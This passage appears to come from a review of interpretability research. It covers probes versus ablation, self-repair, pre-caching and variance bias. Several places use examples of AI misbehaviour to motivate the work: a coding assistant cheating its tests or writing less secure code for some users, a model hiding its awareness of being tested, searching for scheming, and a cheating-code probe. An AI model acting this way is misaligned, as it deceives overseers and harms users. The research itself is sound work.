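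A study of test awareness could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a team measures awareness by the share of transcripts in which a model writes that it may be in a test, and finds a direction that cuts this share from 60% to 2%. The model may have stopped noticing tests, or it may only have stopped mentioning them. In the second case, the team has explained a feature for talking about tests, which is incidental to the real question, and has made the awareness harder to see. Lindsey's point about unspoken reasoning gives reason to think this could happen in practice.

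Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the North Star, to try the method on different data, and to replace the proxy if it is no longer useful. This is sensible, but they don't explain how to recognize when the proxy needs replacing. The North Star usually concerns future models, which nobody can test yet, so a team may find out only after the proxy has failed.

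Researchers who avoid proxy tasks and try to explain a whole model still need a measure of progress, and the usual one, reconstruction error, is also a proxy. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Researchers with a stated goal can at least check the measure against that goal.

### Questions nobody has thought to ask

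Choosing a purpose in advance also draws researchers' attention away from everything else. Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding assistant cheats on its tests. The team explains the features for test files, graders and shortcuts, and fixes what it finds. If the assistant also writes less secure code for users in one country, the features responsible are incidental to the team's question, so nobody looks at them. In the Sonnet case, researchers looked further because the 0% was suspicious, but a team that starts from a problem would have no reason to look for a danger that leaves no such sign.

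One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity and a wish to find deep truths, and that their uses are almost impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin couldn't have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and they might have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years, roughly the horizon DeepMind's team has adopted. The commenter fears that a generation of safety researchers will settle for small improvements and forget that the aim was once a fundamental understanding of intelligence.

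Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risks of AI even if nothing "solves" alignment. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. The first commenter answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that deep learning took over when the field set this aside to pursue results that were easier to measure. The commenter admitted that it is easy to fit history to such a theory afterwards.

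Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they think some of the field should do it, though their own team disagrees about how much to do. In their own work, an exploratory project needs no proxy task at the start, but it should begin in a setting where important phenomena are likely to turn up. This normally rules out very small models such as GPT-2, whose quirks may not carry over to the systems people worry about. The researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms they have found something real and useful. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, again for a fixed period, or try something else.

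Two weeks is a short time to understand something new, but Nanda and colleagues reply that it is a point at which to decide whether to continue, and that some kinds of research need longer. The Sonnet result itself, however, came from Lindsey's group, which works more freely. The group typically picks an interesting behaviour and tries one thing after another until it understands the behaviour. It finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. Nanda and colleagues call the group unusually successful at exploration, and think its experience and choice of subjects justify looser rules than most researchers should adopt. The Sonnet result, their best example, therefore supports choosing an important problem more clearly than it supports organizing the work around a proxy task.

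Their argument for more pragmatism was also about where the next researcher should work, which depends on what other researchers are doing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. If those estimates are right, DeepMind's team had reason to ask for a shift. Anthropic's change of priorities has since moved one of the largest groups in the same direction, which weakens the case for moving more people.

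Researchers can also address the worry about unforeseen dangers by asking a broader question. Nanda and colleagues remain enthusiastic about using SAEs to look for evidence that a model is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. This doesn't require naming the feature in advance. But the broader the question, the more features might bear on it. If the question is whether the model contains anything dangerous at all, researchers can't rule any unexplained feature incidental, so they again have to try to explain every one.

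## Whether a model uses everything it encodes

Experiments since 2020 have found many features that a probe can read but that seem to have little or no effect on the output. It is harder to say how common these are, because ablation and steering can miss features that a model relies on. The proportion matters because if models used nearly everything they encoded, a probe would be enough to show that a feature is used, and counting encoded features would give about the same result as counting used ones.

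### Early evidence

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the task included only examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense using sentences in both tenses. The probe of their simplest network identified the tense correctly 82.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 82.4% when the network was trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. In a related test, starting from random embeddings cut the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60%.

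This showed that networks can encode a property the task doesn't require. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which properties a model does use by removing them from BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from every activation, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 5) and the first probe for nouns uses only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, 2, 5). If a second probe can still find nouns from the second number, deleting that too leaves (0, 0, 5).

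They did this just before BERT's final step, which turns activations into words. With nothing removed, BERT gave the correct word about 94% of the time.

| Property | Accuracy of a probe for it | BERT's word accuracy after removing it | BERT's word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
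| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT encoded where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm its performance. Across all the properties tested, how accurately a probe could detect a property did not predict how much damage removing it would do, although there were only six properties. The result for grammatical relations, in the first row of the table, is hard to interpret because removing them meant deleting 738 of 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

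Removing a property can also remove things that are correlated with it. Word frequency, for example, correlates with part of speech, so a probe for one may be detecting the other (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to BERT's final step and retraining it. With the 45 parts of speech restored, word-prediction accuracy returned to 92.7%, so the loss of that information was enough to explain the drop.

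The result for phrases depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. Its accuracy was as high as 94% because it could see the word. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a hidden word, and earlier layers may have used them whether or not the word was hidden.

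### A truth probe taken apart

To examine more closely what a probe reads, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, gave Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary. They prompted it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, on the last token of the prompt, they computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones. When they compared a true statement with a false one, the true one scored higher along this direction 98% of the time.

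They then ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE in two ways. The first ranking measures how closely a latent's direction d lines up with the probe's weights w:

alignment = |w · d|

If w is (1, 2) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the alignment is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The second ranking measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the latent's value f:

M = score for "True" − score for "False"

sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂f|

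If raising a latent from 3.0 to 3.1 raises M from 2.00 to 2.05, its sensitivity on that text is 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5.

The two rankings shared about 12% of their top latents, far more than expected by chance. They had 2 in common among the top 16 (0.02 expected) and 22 among the top 200 (2.44 expected). But most of the latents best aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

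Next, the researchers ablated three sets of latents: those near the top of both rankings ("shared"), those near the top of the probe's ranking only ("probe-only"), and random ones. They counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Test | Shared latents | Probe-only latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 13–27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average of five random seeds | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
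| Held-out statements | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

In the main test, removing 16 shared latents flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation had not simply garbled its output. Removing the probe-only latents changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones, but changed fewer of the model's answers.

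The gap is narrower in the other two tests. For the held-out test, the researchers chose the latents using half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. The shared latents still had the larger effect, but ablating the probe-only latents flipped more than eight times as many answers as ablating random ones, so the model was using some of them.

A further comparison, with 16 latents in every set, changes what the experiment shows. Ablating the latents with the highest alignment flipped 6.1% of answers, and ablating those with the highest sensitivity flipped 5.4%. Sensitivity measures the effect of a small change, but ablation removes a latent's whole activation, so it has no effect on a latent that is already at zero. Ablating the shared set flipped 12.1%. The most effective set, which flipped 17.6%, contained the latents that contributed most to the probe's score, given both their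 activity and their alignment. Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%.

So the probe had detected something that influences the model's answers, and its actual score was the best guide to which latents mattered. Its weights alone were a poor guide because they don't show which latents are active. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and it comes from one model, one layer and one task.

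Flip rates are also a crude measure of use. An answer flips only if M changes sign, so a fall from 2 to −1 counts but a larger fall from 6 to 1 doesn't. This may be why ablating the shared latents flipped 24% of answers about Spanish translations but none about which class an animal belongs to. The flip rate also depends on the number of latents ablated. It peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents and fell to 10% with 126, because some of the later ones pushed the answer the other way.

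The method also fails if the SAE doesn't capture the information the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe that detects code written to cheat its tests, but the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Ablating the best-aligned latents changed about a third of the probe's classifications on reconstructed activations and almost none on the original activations.

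### Reading and steering in other models

The gap between reading and steering varies widely across models and subjects. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied facts such as Tokyo being in Japan and Messi being a soccer player. They computed a direction for each larger category and checked whether it identified the right members. Then they tried steering with it, for example by subtracting "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany". They counted this as a success if the model then rated Germany above France as the place Paris is part of.

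| Model and subject | Correctly read | Successfully steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, organizations | 96% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, locations | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B, organisms | 80% | 12% |
| Qwen3 14B, research topics | 58% | 12% |

Directions learned from one subject often worked for reading categories in another, but they steered much less well there.

A low steering rate doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the researchers may have used the wrong direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, directions from a standard linear classifier steered successfully 35% of the time, while Sakata and colleagues' directions succeeded 56% of the time on the same facts. As the example of cats and happiness showed, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the one that changes it.

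A failed attempt to steer a representation is more convincing evidence that the model doesn't use it if the same method works on another representation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct encode the entropy of its output, meaning how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Steering this representation barely changed the output's entropy. Graphs of actual entropy against target entropy had slopes of 0.011 for chats and 0.035 for web text, where 1 would mean full control. But the same method did change the output's entropy by about the intended amount when applied to the model's representation of surprise, which is roughly how unlikely the text was.

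In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared reading and steering in Pythia models of six sizes, each at eight stages of training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could read the answer to simple tasks almost perfectly in every model. But adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It lowered the correct answer's score in four of the others and raised it in one. Stronger pushes worked no better, though Xun tested only the probe's direction and only one layer at a time.

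In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found a different order of events in two of the same models. They measured how strongly the model's prediction error depended on the directions that a probe uses for a concept. This dependence first peaked before the probe improved most steeply for 11 of 12 concepts in one model and 9 of 12 in the other. The two results are compatible, since a concept can help the model predict ordinary text even if a push along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's answer to a particular question.

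Another approach is to reverse the probe, as Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Decodability* when they tried to rebuild a speech model's activations from known properties of the recordings. Ordinary probes identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time. But leaving out the speaker made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, while leaving out the speech sounds reduced their accuracy more. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show what the model uses, because it only observes the model. Whether features that account for more of an activation matter more is a separate question.

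Some kinds of latents usually affect the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to a single word. They ablated these latents in 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 of these combinations, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating comparable latents did.

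How well the rest of the activation could make up for the missing latent depended partly on the SAE. Cho and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to the ablated activation, which gives a provisional ranking of possible next tokens. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the latent's word stayed close to its original rank for 96–98% of latents. With most SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, it did so for only 62–71%. The two collections were made for different language models, which could explain some of the difference. But on a single model, Gemma-3-1B, the figure was 91% with GemmaScope and 68% with another type of SAE. Researchers using different SAEs could therefore reach different conclusions about how much a model depends on a latent for the same word.

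### What ablation can miss

The drop in performance after an ablation may also understate how much the model was using the removed component, because later components can make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another partly compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it in several models and on ordinary text, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

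Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is already present before the ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score for "True", and a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, responds by subtracting 4, for a total of 6. If a researcher removes the first neuron's signal, the counterweight stops subtracting and the total falls to 0. The score drops by 6 rather than 10 because the subtraction has stopped too, but it looks as if the model has replaced the other 4.

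They tested this on true and false statements in four models by varying the first neuron's signal gradually. The contribution E of a later component should then follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the first neuron's signal. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the neuron doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when the neuron has its value for the opposite kind of statement. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the first neuron, and γ is negative for a counterweight. In the example above, own is 0 and γ is −4. Of 81 later components, 68 fit the line, and 52 of those were counterweights. But the researchers had picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood and tested only one main task, so other cases of self-repair may work differently.

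Their scale also shows why setting a neuron to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, with a neutral value of 4, halfway between. Setting the neuron to 0 gives a stronger "false" signal than a false statement does (λ = −2). Replacing its value with its average is usually closer to neutral, but the average can still differ from the neutral value for a particular statement.

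Ablation can miss a feature the model uses if another feature can take its place. Suppose the output is the larger of two numbers, and both are 5. Removing either one leaves the output at 5, so only removing both shows that the model was using them. A probe can also miss a feature by reading the wrong token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes latents that are never active on the last token, where the probe reads, but are active earlier in the text, so ablating them still affects the output.

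Ablation can also make a feature look more important than it is, so researchers compare its effect with that of an equally large edit to something else. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that ablating nine selected latents cut a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other, similarly active latents left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the model was using something specific to the selected set.

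### What a feature does

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a feature affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this causal relevance from a causal role, the job a component does in the computation. In its example from neuroscience, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song at once, but birds recover their song after the region is permanently destroyed. The region affects singing, but some of the immediate disruption comes from the shock to other regions that receive its signals.

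In the truth-probe experiment, the shared latents seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. In a test on 800 statements, with the model instructed to deceive, ablating these latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation had not made the model honest. A researcher who saw only that the answers changed could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the latents produce deception.

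Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what it is supposed to do and predicting what should change, where, and what should stay the same. Suppose an auditor thinks that a hiring model uses a feature for the applicant's sex to lower women's scores. Removing the feature should then raise the scores of women's letters and leave the scores of otherwise identical letters from men about the same. If all the scores rise by the same amount, the model may be using the feature, but the auditor's account of how is probably wrong.

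### When to call a feature used

A researcher can reasonably say that a model uses a feature if changing it alters the output more than comparable changes to other features do, including on texts not used to find the feature. If the evidence comes from an SAE latent, the result should also hold for the matching latent in another SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test of this for image models. The researcher trains a second SAE from a different random start, finds the matching latent and ablates that instead. The latent passes if the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first.

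Showing that a model does not use a feature takes more evidence than showing that it does. The researcher should show that the method can detect a real effect, as with surprise and entropy. Researchers can also strengthen the case by trying several directions, looking at earlier tokens, and removing possible backup copies of the feature together. The shared latents in Gemma meet most of the standard for use, at least for short factual statements with an instruction to deceive. The evidence that BERT does not use phrase boundaries is weaker, and applies only to its last step when the word is already in its input.

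Either conclusion applies only to the kinds of text tested. If ablating the feature for the applicant's sex doesn't change the model's scores for 1,000 engineering cover letters, the model might still use that feature when it scores letters that mention a career break.

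## Why models compute features the next word does not need

A model can compute a feature that has no effect on the next word because it needs the feature later. Suppose a machine prints bits in groups of three, where the first two are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit does not help a model predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. Ablating the feature that stores the first bit, and measuring only the prediction of the second, would therefore suggest that the model does not use the first bit at all.

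In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of such a machine. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the machine's state at each point, then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to those beliefs. Distances between the mapped activations closely followed distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between the best next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). So the transformer kept track of differences that didn't matter for the next bit. The match appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined activations from all the layers, and not in the last layer alone, where only the next prediction remains to be made.

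In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) investigated how training produces features that the next word does not need. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction, at a given point in a text, if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. A model may still use such a feature, because the definition depends only on the task. For example, if two clues carry the same information, an optimal predictor can do without either one, so both count as useless even though the model has to use one of them.

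### Three routes to a feature

Training reduces the sum of the prediction errors at every position in a text, so a feature can develop in three ways. Two of these are direct learning, where the feature helps predict the next token, and pre-caching, where attention carries it forward to help predict a later one. In a reference letter that begins "Maria joined our team in 2019", the model doesn't need Maria's sex to predict "joined", but that information will help it predict "she" in the next sentence.

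The third route is circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights trained to compute a feature where it is useful will tend to compute it elsewhere too. For example, weights that identify the sex of a name to help predict pronouns in reference letters will also run on a phone book, where no pronouns follow.

To separate the routes, Rofin and colleagues split up the gradient, which measures how much the error changes when each weight changes slightly. They pick one activation, at position i and some layer, and calculate the gradient twice, once normally and once with that activation frozen, meaning treated as a constant:

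direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(frozen)

pre-cached = sum over all other positions j of [∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ(frozen)]

shared = sum over all positions j of ∇Lⱼ(frozen)

Lⱼ is the error in the prediction at position j, and ∇ stands for its gradient. The direct term measures how changing the weights would affect the next prediction through the chosen activation. The pre-cached term measures the same effect on later predictions. Earlier predictions don't depend on the activation, so they add nothing. The shared term covers every effect that bypasses the activation, but it can still change the activation after the training step because other positions use the same weights.

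In a made-up example, a single weight has a gradient of 5 for the next prediction and 7 for all the others. Freezing the activation lowers these to 3 and 6. The direct term is the first drop, 2, and the pre-cached term is the second, 1. The shared term is the 9 that remains, and the three terms add up to the full gradient of 12.

To trace a feature, Rofin and colleagues train the model twice. After the first run, they fit a probe to find the feature's direction. They then repeat the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, measuring how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final value. For example, if the finished model gives some text a value of 5 along this direction and the half-trained model gives it 3, the mismatch is half the squared difference, ½(5 − 3)² = 2. If the direct part of a training step raises the value to 3.1, the mismatch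 falls to about 1.8, so they add about 0.2 to the feature's direct influence. A negative total would mean that this part of the gradient had, on balance, pushed the feature away from its final value.

### The Majority task

The simplest of their tests is a task called Majority. Each text starts with ten random tokens from an alphabet of three, such as B A C B B A C B A B. The next ten tokens all repeat the most frequent one, here B, or are a random mix of the tied tokens if there is a tie. The feature of interest is "the most frequent token so far". The model needs this feature at the tenth token to predict the eleventh, but it is useless for prediction before then because the next token is random.

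The model doesn't need to prepare this feature in advance, because one attention step at the tenth token can count all ten. But the weights that do this counting also run at the fifth token, where they count the first five. In the models that solved the task, the feature's influence in the first half was mostly of this shared kind, and this changed at the tenth token.

Rofin and colleagues then blocked pre-caching with myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024). It prevents the error at one position from training the model to compute something at earlier positions that would help at the later one. To block sharing, they gave the model one set of weights for the first ten tokens and another for the rest. With both blocks in place, nothing in the second half of a text can affect the weights used in the first half. These models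 had the weakest trace of the feature in the first half, and removing either block made the probes more accurate.

In a harder version, Conditioned Majority, the model has to give the token that most often came straight after an A. To do this, it has to mark each token that follows an A, then count the marked ones. The mark doesn't help the model predict the next token, which is random, but the model needs it for the count. The table shows how often the models got the first token of the answer right.

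| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Sharing blocked | 100% | 100% |
| Pre-caching blocked | 100% | 76% |
| Both blocked | 96% | 76% |

Pre-caching lets a model learn computations in which one layer prepares something for another layer to use at a later token. Tracing the mark's origin was less successful. The mark's influence was clearly pre-cached when sharing was blocked, but it showed no clear pattern in the ordinary model. Rofin and colleagues think the ordinary model had probably learned a less robust shortcut.

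Models can also prepare values they will probably never need. Wu and colleagues gave a small transformer sequences of random numbers. At most positions the correct answer was the current number x, but occasionally it was the sum of sin(10x) for the ten numbers before it. When the sum was the answer at 1% of positions, each sine had a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The transformer still learned to compute the sines in advance, and its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training. Ablating one of these stored values would usually change nothing, but the model relies on them whenever the answer is the sum.

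### The discs that don't matter yet

Othello gives a more realistic test. As the example of "mine" and "yours" showed, probes can read the discs from a model's activations. But when Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, its answers often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The model had recovered "enough of" the board to determine the legal next moves, but not always all of it.

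Rofin and colleagues trained their own Othello model to find out why models compute features that they don't need for the next prediction. They counted a disc as useful if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves, and as useless otherwise. Probes decoded useful discs more accurately than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

| Route | Discs that affect the next legal moves | Discs that do not |
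|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For the useless discs, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero. The model learns them mainly through sharing and, to a lesser extent, pre-caching, and the total influence is clearly lower than for the useful discs. This explains why probes can read the useless discs better than chance but not as well as the useful ones, and why the model confuses boards that have the same legal moves. When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching, the model represented the whole board much worse, but it also played worse and its training was unstable.

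A disc that has no effect now may decide which moves are legal three turns later, so the small pre-cached influence is a little surprising. It may be small because the model receives the full list of moves as input at every turn and can recompute the disc's state when it matters.

These intervals come from a single training run. To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth move, and the results varied a good deal over the course of a game. Their test of usefulness also turns over only one disc at a time. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs in at least one direction. If a move traps two lines, it can stay legal when a disc in one of them is turned over, so that disc may be counted as useless even though the model needs at least one of the two lines.

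### Stories and code

In ordinary text, features that help predict the next word often help with later words too. Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs, because later positions can use them even though the model didn't compute them for that purpose. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without pre-caching, which means computing features specifically for later positions. The loss was slightly lower with pre-caching, 3.28 compared with 3.40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 27 equally likely tokens and choosing among 30. Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones.

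Rofin and colleagues found a much larger difference in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which is equivalent to going from a choice among about 13 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 27. The two studies used different texts, model sizes and amounts of training, so it isn't clear which of these explains the discrepancy.

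The tiny models did not need pre-caching for grammar. Rofin and colleagues tested 20 grammatical features, such as whether a word is a noun or the subject of its sentence, and found that direct influence exceeded pre-cached influence in every layer. Among the features they studied, only how far into the story a word comes owed more to pre-caching than to direct learning, in the middle two of the four layers. That feature alone seems unlikely to account for such a large loss, so pre-caching probably supports other features that they didn't test.

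Retraining a large model twice would cost far too much. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues therefore used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They ablated an SAE latent at the token where it was most active and measured how much the predictions changed over the tokens that followed:

Q = (total change in later predictions) ÷ (change in the next prediction)

If ablating a latent changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04, then Q is (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04) ÷ 0.02 = 5. A high Q suggests pre-caching and a low Q suggests direct learning. The analysis excluded 1,819 of the 16,384 latents because ablating them had little total effect.

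The latents at both extremes mostly concerned code and the formal structure of text.

| Automatic description of the latent | Q |
|---|---|
| Class and method definitions in programs | 13,710.8 |
| Web development, especially dependencies | 6,946.1 |
| Software licences and permissions | 1,853.5 |
| Colons and other punctuation | 756.9 |
| Poverty and marginalized communities | 0.663 |
| The article "An" | 0.011 |
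| French pronouns and their conjugations | 0.006 |
| HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets | 0.002 |

It makes sense that a class definition would have delayed effects, because it determines what may appear many lines later, whereas "An" mainly restricts the next word. Steering with high-Q latents also made the model write more code and punctuation.

The enormous values of Q may be misleading, because a ratio can be high when its denominator is tiny. In code, the next token is often almost certain, so ablating a latent can barely change the prediction. A latent could then have a high Q even if its later effects are modest. Q also describes the model only near the end of training, and it cannot detect sharing, which bypasses the activation that the researcher changes.

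### Delayed effects and planning

A pre-cached feature need not be a plan for a particular word. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens several places ahead from Gemma's activations, and found that high-Q latents contributed less to these maps than low-Q ones. They take this as strong evidence that probes can predict future words mostly because of breadcrumbs.

Some models represent a word before they write it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Features for "accountant" were already active, and ablating them made the model less likely to continue with "an". Here a feature for a later word affects the next one, so a test at the current token would detect it. In rhyming couplets, the effect can come a line later. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features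 at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, though planning many tokens ahead was still rare.

A probe may also find information about a later word at a position where the model doesn't use it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the line break between the two lines of a couplet in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two switched when Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the rhyming word itself, so they were using the rhyme information there, not the copy at the line break.

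### What to test before calling a feature incidental

An ablation test that measures only the effect on the next token will wrongly classify pre-cached features as unused. Suppose an auditor ablates the feature for the applicant's sex at the name "Maria" in a reference letter. The next word, "joined", is as likely as before, but the hiring model's score at the end of the letter may change, so the auditor has to measure the score too.

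Checking which words a latent makes more likely isn't enough either. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a latent can change how strongly later positions attend to the token where it is active. The latent can then control what information the model retrieves without itself making any recognizable word more likely.

Features that arise only through sharing are more likely to be incidental. The sex of each name in a phone book is an example, if ablating it changes neither the next entry nor any later one. But the auditor can ignore that feature only for phone books. How a feature arose also doesn't settle how the model uses it now, because later layers can learn to use a feature once sharing has put it into the activations.

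## Whether a strong signal or a clear label shows that a feature matters

A large SAE has millions of latents, too many to ablate each one on every kind of text. Researchers therefore often start with features that account for much of the variation in the activations, or with latents that have a clear label. They also tend to set aside latents that look like by-products of SAE training. Experiments have shown that each of these habits can lead researchers to misjudge which features matter.

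### Strong signals

The variance of a set of activations measures how much they change from one text to the next. Many standard methods favour features that account for a lot of this variance. An SAE's reconstruction error, for example, rises most when the SAE misses a feature that changes the activation a lot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few directions.

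To find out whether variance is a good guide to importance, Lampinen and colleagues built tasks in which two features had equally important jobs. In the simplest, a small network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to give two answers:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

A, W, X, Y and Z are five of the inputs, and the rest are noise. The hard answer is 1 if an odd number of its four inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network learned to give both answers perfectly, even for inputs it had not seen in training, and computed both in the same way from its last layer of activations. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment.

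A weak signal can affect the output as much as a strong one because the next step can amplify it. Suppose the easy feature switches one number in the activation between −3 and 3, and the hard feature switches another between −1 and 1. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. If the output weights are 1 for the first number and 3 for the second, both answers are equally strong. In the real network, adding or subtracting a feature's direction flipped that feature's answer for every input without changing the other answer, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

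A researcher who relied on principal component analysis (PCA) would have missed the hard feature, which is half of what this network computes. Along the top two components, the activations form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature has almost no visible effect. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than chance. The hard answers improved on chance only when they kept at least four components.

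### Why some features have more variance

This is partly because the network learns the easy feature almost at once, and features it learns early tend to end up with more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest of the gap has to do with how many ways there are to compute a feature. A network can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check for X without Y, or Y without X. These methods produce different intermediate values, and a network can mix them, which spreads the variance over several patterns. The natural ways to represent the easy feature, however, are all equivalent. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. When the network learned both features together,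 a large gap remained even with all those patterns counted.

Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them, although the network got both right. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier tended to explain more variance.

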